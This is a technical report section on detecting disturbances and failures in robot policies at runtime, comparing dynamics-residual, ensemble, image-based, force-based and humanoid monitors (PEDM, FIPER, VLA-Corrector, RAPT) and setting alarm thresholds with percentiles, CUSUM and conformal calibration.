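PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), Haider and colleagues' dynamics detector from the box-carrying tests, consists of five probabilistic networks. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on its own resampled version of the recordings, so their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and can differ where data are scarce.

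At each control step, PEDM works as follows:

1. Each network $b$ takes the current state and action and produces a mean and a variance for every variable of the next state.
2. The program draws 200 random samples from each network's prediction, which gives 1,000 possible next states.
3. The robot moves, and the program computes the mean squared error between each sample and the measured state.
4. The smallest of the 1,000 errors is the anomaly score:

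$$h = \min_{\substack{b = 1,\dots,5 \\ k = 1,\dots,200}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat s^{(b,k)}_{t+1,i} - s_{t+1,i}\right)^2$$

Taking the minimum means that a step counts as normal if at least one prediction is close to the actual motion. This suits motions with several ordinary outcomes, such as a foot that may or may not slip a little. Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and maximum, but the minimum separated disturbed from nominal steps best in every scenario.

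The minimum can miss a disturbance, because with enough samples one of them will land near any outcome. Haider and colleagues acknowledge this but did not see it happen with 200 samples per network, because their states had 5 to 23 variables and a sample has to be close in all of them. They also found that sampling worked better than the likelihood, especially on the larger states, because many variables always deviate a little, and together these deviations can make even a nominal state look very improbable.

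### Why disagreement is a different signal

An ensemble also offers a score that does not depend on the outcome at all, namely how much its members disagree. The total spread of their predictions for one variable has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{b=1}^{5}\sigma_b^2}_{\text{expected noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{b=1}^{5}\left(\mu_b - \bar\mu\right)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

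Disagreement between the networks' predictions is large when the current state and action differ from the training data, because the data do not determine what the networks should predict there. It can be computed before the robot moves, but it cannot reveal a change in the physics until that change has put the robot in a state unlike those in the training data.

If a robot picks up a heavy box and then accelerates at its usual speed and with its usual command, all five networks predict close to the usual acceleration, because this speed and command appeared thousands of times in their training data. The added weight makes all five predictions wrong, and because the networks agree, the error can only be detected by comparing the predictions with the measured motion.

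If the robot crouches lower than it ever did in the recordings, the networks may disagree strongly even though nothing is wrong with the robot or the floor. Their predictions are also likely to be poor, which raises the prediction error and can cause a false alarm. It therefore makes sense to compute both signals, because a large error suggests that the physics has changed if the networks mostly agree, but may only mean that the model lacks data if they disagree strongly.

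Haider and colleagues also tested the spread of all 1,000 samples as a score. Its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.74 on the four tasks, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for the smallest sampled error. They suspect that the networks often make the same overconfident mistake. The spread also includes the expected noise, which makes this a slightly unfair test of disagreement, but the payload example suggests that a measure of disagreement alone would have the same basic problem. Disagreement worked for the value networks that scored impossible robot skills because the inputs themselves were new.

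### How a hidden load shows up

A worked example shows how large these signals are. A wheeled robot weighs 30 kg, runs on a level floor and takes 50 control steps per second. Under a net force of 60 N, its speed should rise in one step by

$$\Delta v = \frac{F}{m}\,\Delta t = \frac{60}{30} \times 0.02 = 0.04 \text{ m/s}.$$

Someone then puts a 10 kg load on it without updating the model. The same force now moves 40 kg, and the speed rises by only $\frac{60}{40} \times 0.02 = 0.03$ m/s. The residual is −0.01 m/s.

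If sensor noise gives each residual a standard deviation of 0.005 m/s, the load shifts the residual by 2 standard deviations in a single step. That is too little for a reliable alarm, because an alarm with its threshold at that level would go off in about 2.3 percent of nominal steps, or more than once a second.

Averaging over 20 steps reduces the noise in the mean to $0.005/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.0011$ m/s, so the load shifts the mean by about 9 standard deviations. Twenty steps take 0.4 seconds, which is all the time the falling humanoid has for detection, but the load can be detected before all 20 steps in the window are loaded. After 9 loaded steps, or 0.18 seconds, the average has already shifted by 4 standard deviations.

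The calculation assumes that the noise is independent from step to step, which is often untrue on real robots. If errors at neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the speed estimate passes through a smoothing filter, the load stands out from the noise by only about 3.4 standard deviations after 20 steps. Averaging does not reduce a constant error in the model, such as a wrong friction value.

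The residual also doesn't identify the cause. A motor that delivers only 75 percent of its force would push the unloaded robot with 45 N, and the speed would again rise by 0.03 m/s. The weak motor and the load give the same residual at every force, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. A dragging brake that takes away 15 N also gives the same residual at 60 N, but not at 120 N, where the load reduces the speed gain by 0.02 m/s per step and the brake still reduces it by only 0.01 m/s.

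When the net force on the robot is zero, the residual is zero whether the robot weighs 30 kg or 40 kg, because the model correctly predicts no change in speed. A robot that is loaded while parked, or that cruises at constant speed, therefore gives the monitor no evidence of the load until it has to brake. By then the longer stopping distance may matter a great deal. If the brakes apply a fixed force that stops the unloaded robot from 1.5 m/s in about 1.1 m, the loaded robot needs 1.5 m. One remedy is to make the robot speed up gently after each stop, so that the monitor can detect a load before the robot goes near people.

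PEDM would do badly on this example if speed were the only variable. With a predicted speed of 0.04 m/s and a spread of 0.005 m/s, about two of its 1,000 samples would fall within 0.0001 m/s of the loaded robot's actual speed of 0.03 m/s, so the smallest error would be nearly zero. With 20 variables, a close match by chance is rare, but scatter in the other 19 keeps the score above some minimum, so a small shift in one variable is still hard to detect. For a disturbance that an engineer can describe in advance, such as a payload, averaging the signed residual of the affected variable is better.

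### When the policy works from camera images

A policy that works from images may not have a short list of positions and speeds to predict. A 640-by-480-pixel colour image contains 921,600 numbers, most of which describe surroundings such as the table, the wall and the lighting. Monitors for these policies usually work on an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image, meant to capture its content.

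The most direct method measures the distance between the current embedding and the nearest one in a stored set of normal embeddings. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* for an arm that reaches for a door handle. They collected 3,700 normal images from a camera on the arm's wrist and converted each into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The monitor raised an alarm when the distance to the nearest stored embedding exceeded a threshold.

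On 467 new images, the monitor caught 82.3 percent of the 96 abnormal ones, and 73.8 percent of its alarms were correct. It therefore raised about 28 false alarms on the 371 normal images. At its speed of 15 images a second, that rate would produce roughly one false alarm per second.

The errors show that the distance measures how much the camera image changes, whether or not something has gone wrong. The monitor detected a hand in front of the camera, which changes the image a great deal, but it also raised false alarms for motion blur, a normal result of moving. It missed the gripper's collision with the door handle because the camera view hardly differed from an ordinary approach.

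### FIPER: unfamiliar images and uncertain plans

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only if the recent images look unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are also uncertain. It requires both because policies can often cope with an unfamiliar view.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation. It trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose random weights stay fixed, using only embeddings from successful runs. The two networks' outputs differ more on unfamiliar embeddings, so FIPER uses the squared difference as its score. The embeddings come from the policy's own image encoder, so the score is based on the features the policy uses to act.

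These policies generate actions at random from a learned distribution, in sequences called chunks. To measure uncertainty, FIPER draws a batch of chunks for the same observation, sorts the actions for each future step into bins and computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the actions scatter.

Entropy works better than variance here because a task often has several good solutions. If five of ten sampled plans pass an obstacle on the left and five on the right, the variance is large even though the policy is not undecided. The plans fill only two bins, so the entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the policy is undecided and the ten plans land in ten different bins, the entropy is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, even if all ten are close together.

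FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and compares the sum with a threshold. It sets the thresholds with conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting false alarms, using only successful runs (50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one).

The tests covered five tasks, including two on real robots, folding a rope and pushing a chair. On average, FIPER detected 92 percent of the failed runs and raised a false alarm in 35 percent of the successful ones. The first correct alarm came after 30 percent of the maximum run time. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 16 percent of successful runs, but FIPER then detected only 72 percent of failures, and the first correct alarm came later, after 47 percent of the maximum run time.

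Most of the reduction in false alarms comes from requiring both scores to be high. When a high value of either score was enough to raise an alarm, with the same type of threshold as in the main result, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95 percent of the successful runs.

These averages combine very different results from individual tasks. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.96 for pushing the chair but only 0.66 for sorting blocks. The researchers also chose the window lengths and the type of threshold that worked best across these same tasks, so accuracy may well be lower on a new robot.

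Neither FIPER score compares a command with its result. FIPER handled the rope task well, where a twisted rope bends differently, but a camera can also see that the rope has changed. A single image doesn't show that a motor has lost a fifth of its strength. FIPER could react only after the arm had fallen far enough behind for the images or joint readings to look strange and for the policy to become unsure what to do.

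### VLA-Corrector: expected and actual visual change

*VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) returns to the dynamics residual but computes it from image features. It monitors vision-language-action models, such as π0.5, a successor to π0, that plan up to 50 actions at a time and normally carry them out without using new images. If someone moves a cup while the arm is reaching for it, the arm continues towards the cup's old position.

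VLA-Corrector trains a separate network of about 40 million parameters on recordings of successful demonstrations. The network takes the current image features $Z_t$ and the action $a_t$ and predicts how the features will have changed $k$ steps later. Predicting the change removes the static background, for the same reason that it helps with positions and speeds. While the robot moves, the monitor compares the expected change with the actual one:

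$$E_t = 1 - \cos\left(\Delta Z^{\text{expected}}_{t+k},\; \Delta Z^{\text{actual}}_{t+k}\right)$$

The score is 0 if the features changed in the expected direction, 1 if the expected and actual changes are unrelated, and 2 if they are opposite. The alarm threshold is the median of the last 15 scores plus three times their typical deviation from that median. An alarm is raised when the score exceeds this threshold for five steps in a row. The system then discards the remaining actions and uses the policy to generate a new plan, steering it in the direction that would undo the deviation.

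On a real six-joint arm, the success rate rose most when people moved the object or the target while the robot was working, from 40.0 to 68.3 percent (24 to 41 of 60 attempts). It rose from 56.7 to 73.3 percent on precise alignment tasks and from 70.0 to 78.3 percent on ordinary pick-and-place tasks.

The simulated gains are less certain. On the MetaWorld tasks, π0.5 alone succeeded in 48.7 percent of runs, but Pan and colleagues give three different averages for the full system: 64.35, 58.7 and 54.3 percent. On another set of tasks, with 5,000 runs per method, the full system raised success from 65.4 to 73.1 percent. A version of π0.5 that had no monitor but planned more often, and took as long per step as the full system, reached 69.4 percent, so part of that gain does not require a monitor.

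A further experiment separated the effect of the alarm from that of the correction. All versions planned about equally often, and each completed 2,500 runs. Replanning at fixed intervals succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs. Replanning when the alarm went off succeeded in 62.4 percent, a difference too small to count as an improvement. Success reached 67.1 percent only when the system also steered the new plan. In this test, therefore, most of the benefit came from knowing the direction of the error rather than when it occurred.

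The score has two limitations for physical disturbances. First, the cosine doesn't measure the size of a change. If a heavy load reduced every feature's change to three quarters of the expected amount, the direction would be the same and the score would be 0. A collision that stops the arm is easier to detect, because the remaining change is mostly noise and points in no consistent direction. Second, the threshold is based on recent scores, so a disturbance counts as normal if it was there from the start or raises the score for more than half of the 15-step window.

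The monitor takes 27 milliseconds to compute, well within the arm's 100-millisecond control step. However, the alarm requires high scores at five steps in a row, which adds a delay of 0.4 seconds after the first high score, on top of the $k$ steps over which the change builds up. That delay is acceptable for an arm that places cubes, but it would use up the time available to detect a humanoid's fall. Pan and colleagues also report failures in tight insertions, where friction or a small height error stopped the part even though the camera view looked right.

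### Expected and actual contact force

A force signal is most useful in insertion tasks. In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to push plugs into sockets and to predict, along with each movement, the forces that the gripper should encounter. Fifty times a second, a monitor adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and measured forces and torques, three of each. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the robot stops and signals for human help.

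The measured force is calculated from the joint torques, so it requires no wrist sensor but does depend on a good model of the arm. In five plug-insertion tests, two simulated and three real, an average of 98.8 percent of the force monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 73.2 percent for a monitor based on position error. Position error is a weaker signal in this task because a plug that jams a millimetre from the socket is still close to its expected position, even though the force on it is far from normal.

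Huang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each task and signal so that every monitor in this comparison caught every failure. An engineer who does not know in advance which runs will fail cannot choose thresholds that way, so the figures would be lower in practice. Each task also had only 50 test samples.

This signal shows nothing unusual before contact, even if the arm is carrying a plug towards the wrong socket. A harmless contact can also produce a large error, because the policy updates its force prediction only once a second and the plug may meet the socket slightly earlier than predicted.

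The table below applies each signal to three disturbances. Most entries follow from how the score works, not from tests, so a team should check them on its own robot.

| Signal | Extra load inside a closed box | Target moved during a reach | Arm hits an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum observer | Yes, once the arm bears the weight | No | Yes |
| Learned dynamics residual | Only while the load alters the measured motion | Only if the state includes the target | Yes |
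| Ensemble disagreement | No, while states and commands stay familiar | Only if the new position is unfamiliar | Only if the robot ends up in an unfamiliar state |
| Image distance | Only if the arm visibly sags or lags | Only if the view is unlike the stored ones | Unreliable: Santhanam and colleagues' monitor missed a collision |
| FIPER | Only if the view or joint readings become strange and the plans uncertain | Only if the view is unfamiliar and the plans uncertain | Same as for the load |
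| VLA-Corrector | Only if the direction of visual change differs | Often, as the tests by Pan and colleagues suggest | Probably, if the arm stops |
| Contact-force mismatch | Yes, if the force estimate includes the weight | Not before contact | Yes |

No camera-based signal in the table reliably detects a hidden load, and the momentum observer cannot detect a moved target. A robot that acts on camera images still has joint encoders and motor currents, so it can run a momentum observer alongside a visual monitor without changing the policy. If the torque residual rises while the images look normal, the likely causes are a load, a weak motor or an unseen contact. If only the visual score rises, the engineer should check the scene and the camera first.

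## Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor that checks a humanoid 50 times a second makes 1.44 million checks in an eight-hour shift. If 0.1 percent of nominal steps cross the threshold, the monitor raises about 1,440 false alarms per shift, or one every 20 seconds. Reducing that to one per shift requires a false-positive rate of about 0.00007 percent per step.

Papers on failure detection often give the false-positive rate per run rather than per hour, and the two figures can look very different. With one-minute runs, a rate of 0.5 percent per run means one false alarm every 200 minutes, or 2.4 per eight-hour shift. That is 0.3 an hour, three times the limit for the imaginary box-carrying humanoid, which is allowed only 0.1 false alarms an hour while it walks. An engineer should convert every rate to alarms per hour before comparing it with a specification.

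### Percentiles and margins

The simplest method is to record a robot's scores in normal operation and set the threshold at a fixed percentile, so that a known share of the recorded steps lies above it. In their box-carrying tests, Haider and colleagues allowed one normal step in a hundred to raise an alarm. At 50 Hz, that rate would produce 14,400 alarms in an eight-hour shift.

Stricter percentiles need much longer recordings. A three-minute recording at 50 Hz contains 9,000 steps, so only nine lie above the 99.9th percentile, and a single stumble could produce all nine. Estimating a rate of one in 1.44 million steps, or one per eight-hour shift, requires recording several full shifts.

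Watching many signals at once makes the problem worse. If a monitor has 140 independent channels, each with its own threshold at the 99.9th percentile, at least one channel crosses its threshold in 13 percent of nominal steps, or more than six times a second.

The maximum-plus-margin rule puts the threshold above everything in the recording:

$$\text{threshold} = \text{highest nominal score} + k \times \text{standard deviation of the nominal scores}$$

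The margin is necessary because new data soon exceed an old maximum. If a new step is equally likely to rank anywhere among 9,000 recorded steps, it has a 1 in 9,001 chance of being the highest. With no margin, one channel would therefore raise a false alarm about once every three minutes, the length of the recording.

A large margin stops those alarms but makes the monitor insensitive to small, lasting changes. If the score is Gaussian, the highest of 9,000 values is about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, so a margin of $k = 5$ puts the threshold at 8.8. A disturbance that raises the score by 2 standard deviations would take more than a century, on average, to cross that threshold. With $k = 3$, it would take about seven hours. The rule suits faults that raise the score sharply, such as a collision, but another method is needed to help detect faults that raise it only slightly.

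### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over successive steps, so that a small deviation eventually raises an alarm if it persists. Page developed it in 1954 to monitor factory processes. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give the usual form, which in this report's terms is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - K), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

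Here $z_t$ is the residual divided by its normal standard deviation, and $K$ is an allowance called the slack. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $H$. When the robot is operating normally, $z_t$ averages zero, so subtracting the slack at every step pulls the sum back toward zero. The best slack is half the shift the engineer wants to detect.

The hidden 10 kg load on the wheeled robot shifted the residual by 2 standard deviations, so the slack should be 1. Let the threshold be 5, and suppose the first six loaded steps give values of 1.6, 2.5, 2.1, 0.9, 2.8 and 3.1. The sum goes to 0.6, 2.1, 3.2, 3.1, 4.9 and 7.0, and the alarm comes at the sixth step, after 0.12 seconds. None of the six values is remarkable alone. Even a value of 3.1 or more turns up about every 20 seconds on a nominal robot. (The load makes the robot accelerate too slowly, so its residual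 is negative, and the monitor has to flip the sign or keep a second sum for downward shifts.)

Siegmund's approximation gives the average number of steps before an alarm:

$$\text{ARL} = \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = H + 1.166,$$

where $\Delta$ is the mean of $z_t$ minus the slack. With the load, $\Delta = 2 - 1 = 1$. Without it, $\Delta = 0 - 1 = -1$. For $H = 5$, $b$ is 6.166, which gives

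$$\text{loaded: } \frac{e^{-12.33} + 12.33 - 1}{2} \approx 5.7 \text{ steps}, \qquad \text{nominal: } \frac{e^{12.33} - 12.33 - 1}{2} \approx 113{,}400 \text{ steps}.$$

The monitor therefore detects the load in about 6 steps but raises a false alarm about every 38 minutes, or nearly 13 times per shift. A slightly higher threshold reduces false alarms to an acceptable rate.

| Threshold $H$ | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a shift of 2 standard deviations |
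|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 minutes | 4.7 steps (0.09 s) |
| 5 | 38 minutes | 5.7 steps (0.11 s) |
| 6.3 | 8 hours | 6.9 steps (0.14 s) |
| 8 | 254 hours | 8.7 steps (0.17 s) |

A derivation in *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only linearly. In this example, each extra unit of threshold multiplies the time between false alarms by about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and adds one step of delay. A monitor that tests each step separately would need a threshold of 4.8 standard deviations to reach one false alarm per shift, and would then take 8.6 seconds on average to detect the same load.

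A humanoid with twelve leg joints needs 24 sums, two per joint to track upward and downward changes, and any of them can trigger a false alarm. Raising the threshold to about 7.9 brings the total back to one false alarm per shift but lengthens the detection delay to 8.5 steps.

The engineer also has to decide which size of shift to tune for. With slack 1 and threshold 6.3, a shift of half a standard deviation takes more than a minute to detect, because the slack absorbs most of it. A sum with slack 0.25 and threshold 23 has the same false-alarm rate and detects that small shift in 1.8 seconds, but takes about 14 steps to detect a shift of two standard deviations. Running both sums side by side covers both cases but requires slightly higher thresholds.

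### When residuals are correlated or heavy-tailed

All of these figures assume that the residuals are Gaussian and independent from step to step, and that the engineer knows their standard deviation exactly. Real robots rarely meet these assumptions, and the false-alarm rate is very sensitive to all three.

If the speed estimate refreshes only ten times a second while the monitor reads it 50 times a second, every noise value enters the sum five times. A noise value above 2 then adds more than $5 \times (2 - 1) = 5$, which is enough for an alarm at the original threshold. Such values make up 2.3 percent of all noise values, so false alarms come at least once every 4.4 seconds on average, instead of every 38 minutes. The threshold meant to give one false alarm per shift would give one about every 6 seconds.

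If the monitor uses each value only once, a threshold of about 5.5 keeps it to one false alarm per shift. The delay is then about 6 refreshes, or 0.6 seconds, which is more than the 0.4 seconds available for detecting a humanoid's fall. Readings with repeated noise contain less information than readings with fresh noise, and no threshold can make up for that.

Correlation usually comes from filtering or from errors in the model. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) describes the common remedy, which is to separate out the predictable part of the signal and monitor the independent remainder. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.8, the monitor can subtract 0.8 times the previous residual from the current one. This restores the false-alarm rate but also removes most of the disturbance. After the first step, a shift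 of 2 standard deviations in the residual shrinks to 0.67 standard deviations in the remainder, and detection takes nearly a second. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) also found that CUSUM has difficulty detecting shifts in positively correlated data.

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian does. A standard test case is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scaled to a standard deviation of 1, it produces a value above 6 about once in 1,050 steps, compared with once in a billion for a Gaussian. With slack 1 and threshold 5, one such value is enough to raise an alarm by itself, so false alarms occur at least once every 21 seconds on average.

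*Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (Lombard and van Zyl, 2017) deals with this by replacing each residual with its sign and the rank of its size among all residuals so far. In the simplest version, no single reading can add more than about 1.73 to the sum, however large it is. The false-alarm rate no longer depends on the shape or standard deviation of the distribution, as long as the residuals are independent and symmetric around zero.

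Not needing to estimate the standard deviation is an advantage. If the true standard deviation is 20 percent larger than the estimate, a threshold set to give one false alarm per shift gives one every ten minutes. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic example in which using an estimated variance changed the time between false alarms by a factor of about a hundred.

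Another option is to find the threshold by resampling instead of using a formula. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) tested this on skewed data with a target of one false alarm every 200 samples. The ordinary CUSUM's interval between false alarms was well above or below the target, while the resampled version averaged 207 samples in one of the skewed cases. For correlated data, *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) resamples blocks of consecutive values, which preserves the correlation within each block, and adjusts the threshold until the simulated false-alarm rate matches the target. A robotics team could do the same with its nominal recordings. But resampling can't produce a spike that isn't in the recordings, so a few minutes of data still provide little information about events that happen once per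 shift.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration avoids assumptions about the shape of the noise by treating each run as a single data point. It works as follows:

1. Record $n$ nominal runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Take the highest score in each run.
3. Choose the tolerable share $\alpha$ of nominal runs with a false alarm.
4. Sort the $n$ maxima and set the threshold at number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest.

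With 19 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th-lowest score, which is the highest. A new nominal run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the other 19 is 1 in 20, or 5 percent. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores. It also holds when steps within a run are correlated, because the calculation compares whole runs.

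The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new run could just as well have been one of the 19. A worn gearbox, a warmer motor, a new floor or a retrained policy breaks exchangeability. Treating successive steps of one run as separate runs also breaks it.

With $n$ nominal runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$, which is 25 percent for three runs and about 9 percent for ten. A rate of 0.5 percent requires 199 runs. A rate of one false alarm per shift of 480 one-minute runs requires 479, which is nearly a full shift of recordings. If a team asks for a lower rate than its data support, the correct threshold is infinite.

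The 5 percent false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. With 19 runs, about one set in seven gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10 percent. Software that takes the ordinary 95th percentile of the maxima, without the $n+1$ correction, also loses the exact guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector that represents a scene as a graph of objects, uses the uncorrected percentile and so describes its error level as approximate.

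Robot tasks often have risky moments, such as a grasp, when even successful runs score high. FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore lets the threshold vary over the run. It splits the successful runs into two groups and averages the first group's scores at each moment. For every run in the second group, it finds the largest deviation from that average, and the 95th percentile of these deviations sets the width of the threshold band. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for vision-language-action models, uses the same kind of band.

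A threshold that changes as the task progresses can trigger the alarm much earlier. In a simulated task in which an arm puts a square nut on a peg, replacing one older detector's constant threshold with the band moved its average alarm from step 352 to step 119. Successful runs take about 151 steps, so with the constant threshold the average alarm came long after the task should have ended. On a task with a drinks can, however, the band made the same detector less accurate.

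### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration on nominal runs limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about disturbed runs. A detector that output random numbers would also meet the false-alarm guarantee, and at $\alpha = 0.05$ it would catch only 5 percent of the disturbances. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* acknowledges this limitation of its monitor, FIPER. A guarantee about failures would require failure data, which the method avoids collecting.

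In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) train five networks to reconstruct the next state from the current one and collect the reconstruction errors from normal operation. They sort these errors and set the threshold a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm if all five networks' errors exceed the threshold. They claim this guarantees a true-positive rate of $1 - \delta$.

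However, the calibration errors are all nominal, so the guarantee also requires assuming that a disturbance makes errors at least as large as normal. With a single network and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold lies above only 5 percent of the nominal errors, so the network flags at least 95 percent of disturbed steps but also 95 percent of nominal ones. At $\delta = 0.999$ the threshold is usable, but the guaranteed detection rate is 0.1 percent.

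Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high true-positive rate leads to a high false-positive rate. To reduce false positives, they require five networks to agree before raising an alarm, but this also lowers the true-positive rate. If the networks' errors were independent, the guaranteed true-positive rate would fall from 95 percent to 77 percent.

The detector itself may still be useful. In 2,000 episodes across four simulated tasks, Prashant and colleagues measured its AUROC at 0.73 to 0.81 for detecting changed physics or perturbed actions, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. But AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so these results don't test the guarantee.

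Even the limit on false alarms can fail after harmless changes in conditions. On real two-armed robots, FAIL-Detect set its bands from runs with a flat red towel or a familiar cleaning towel. When the towel started crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or was a new colour, most of the detectors flagged many successful runs, in some cases nearly all of them. In simulation, by contrast, the bands still worked after the camera moved by 10 cm.

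The small number of real runs adds to the uncertainty. FAIL-Detect used more than 500 successful runs to set the width of its simulated bands for one type of policy, but had only 12 to 23 for its real ones. A 5 percent guarantee needs at least 19 runs. Changing $\alpha$ had little effect in the real tasks because, with so few runs, the percentile often stayed at the same value.

FIPER's conformal band also raised more false alarms than intended, flagging 16 percent of successful test runs when the target rates were between 1 and 10 percent. The tests included altered objects and starting positions absent from the calibration runs, and the detector had trained on the same runs that set its thresholds. The conformal guarantee does not cover FIPER's main result, because that result comes from a looser threshold that takes a separate percentile at each moment.

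### RAPT: a monitor for a walking humanoid

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) presents a Unitree G1 monitor designed for very low false-alarm rates. It runs at 50 Hz alongside policies that walk, throw and perform two dances. A near miss motivated the work, when an unfamiliar payload led a policy to make a fast movement that almost made the robot hit itself.

RAPT trains entirely on simulated nominal runs. A recurrent network compresses and reconstructs about 140 sensor and command values, except for walking, where it predicts the next values. It outputs a mean and a variance for each channel, so the score is a negative log-likelihood, as with other probabilistic residuals. Collecting the data and training take less than 15 minutes on consumer hardware, and each check takes 1.6 of the 20 milliseconds available.

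Three gates watch the robot, and any one of them can raise the alarm.

| Gate | Raises an alarm when | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Per channel | Any channel's score exceeds its calibration maximum by 5 standard deviations | A fault in one joint or sensor |
| Global | The average score over all channels exceeds its maximum by 3 standard deviations | A mild deviation across the whole body |
| Range | A raw value leaves its nominal range by more than 5 percent of the range's width in simulation, or 20 percent on hardware | Extreme postures and speeds |

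The per-channel margin is wider because there are about 140 chances of a false alarm at every step. Munn and colleagues chose maxima over percentiles because joint speeds and similar signals are heavy-tailed, and percentile thresholds on so many channels caused too many false alarms. On the real robot, they set the thresholds from a brief period of nominal operation. This provides very few runs, so conformal reasoning alone could not guarantee a low false-alarm rate. The method therefore also relies on the margins to limit false alarms, with no theoretical guarantee of how well they do so.

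In simulation, 4,096 robots ran in parallel on each task. Half were undisturbed, and each of the others had one of 15 kinds of sensor, physics or software fault. The table gives the share of disturbed episodes that each monitor caught when 0.5 percent of undisturbed episodes raised a false alarm. All the monitors had the range gate. The LSTM-VAE, an older recurrent network of a similar kind, was the strongest competitor.

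| Monitor | Throwing | Walking | First dance | Second dance | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT | 72% | 74% | 67% | 75% | 72% | 0.92 |
| LSTM-VAE | 30% | 36% | 44% | 42% | 38% | 0.77 |
| Isolation Forest | 24% | 34% | 42% | 38% | 34% | 0.69 |
| Deep SVDD | 29% | 31% | 41% | 37% | 34% | 0.67 |
| PatchAD | 14% | 16% | 17% | 16% | 16% | 0.73 |

RAPT's average is 34 percentage points higher than the LSTM-VAE's. (The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 37 percent, which does not match these averages.) PatchAD has a better AUROC than Isolation Forest but catches less than half as many disturbances. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while an engineer who can tolerate very few false alarms cares only about the strictest ones. Even RAPT misses more than a quarter of the disturbed episodes at this setting.

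Munn and colleagues trained 48 variants to test which design choices matter. The largest effect came from how the monitor combines the channels. Variants that used the highest channel score caught 54 percent of disturbed episodes on average, compared with 40 percent for those that used the mean, because averaging hides a change in a single channel. If one ankle channel's score rises by 14, the mean over 140 channels rises by only 0.1. Predicting a variance for each channel raised the average detection rate from 43 to 53 percent, and giving the network a memory raised it from 44 to 52. Compressing the data only mildly added 8 percentage points. Whether the network predicted the next values or reconstructed the current ones made almost no difference overall, although prediction worked better for walking.

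In simulation, adding the range gate lowered RAPT's average from 75 to 72 percent, because the gate's own false alarms used up part of the 0.5 percent allowance. On the real robot, adding it raised the number of anomalous runs caught from 16 to 18 out of 24. These runs involved pushes, soft ground, payloads, different shoes and obstacles. The range gate alone, which needs no learning, caught 15, and the LSTM-VAE caught 12. The network did better than the gate on contacts with walls and mild stumbles, where every reading stayed within its normal range.

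The other three hardware trials were nominal, and neither RAPT nor any of the methods compared with it raised a false alarm in them. Three runs are far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. Even a monitor that raised a false alarm in one out of five nominal runs would raise none in three runs about half the time.

After an alarm, the robot carries out a response the operator chose beforehand, such as standing still, stepping backwards or increasing the damping in its joints for a controlled fall. A separate program then works out which channels contributed most to the score over the previous four seconds and passes them to a language model, which picks one of 21 causes. The model identified the cause correctly in 12 of 16 real failures, and in 14 when it also had a camera image. The diagnosis helps engineers repair the robot, but it is made only after the robot has responded.

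All the hardware trials used one model of robot in short sessions, so they don't show whether the thresholds still work after months of wear. Munn and colleagues also warn that their calibration ignores the shape of each channel's distribution and may miss subtle anomalies. RAPT has no cumulative sum (CUSUM), so a small, sustained increase in one channel's score can go undetected indefinitely if it stays below the threshold of the maximum plus 5 standard deviations. Adding a CUSUM to a few important channels, such as the ankle torques, would catch such increases with little extra computation.

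### Recalibrating on the real robot

A monitor trained in simulation nearly always needs new thresholds on hardware. Real friction, sensor noise and delays differ from the simulated ones and add a constant offset to the residuals. With an offset of only half a standard deviation, the CUSUM set to give one false alarm per shift would give one about every 68 seconds. Measuring the average residual on the real robot and subtracting it removes the offset. RAPT's higher real-world maxima serve much the same purpose.

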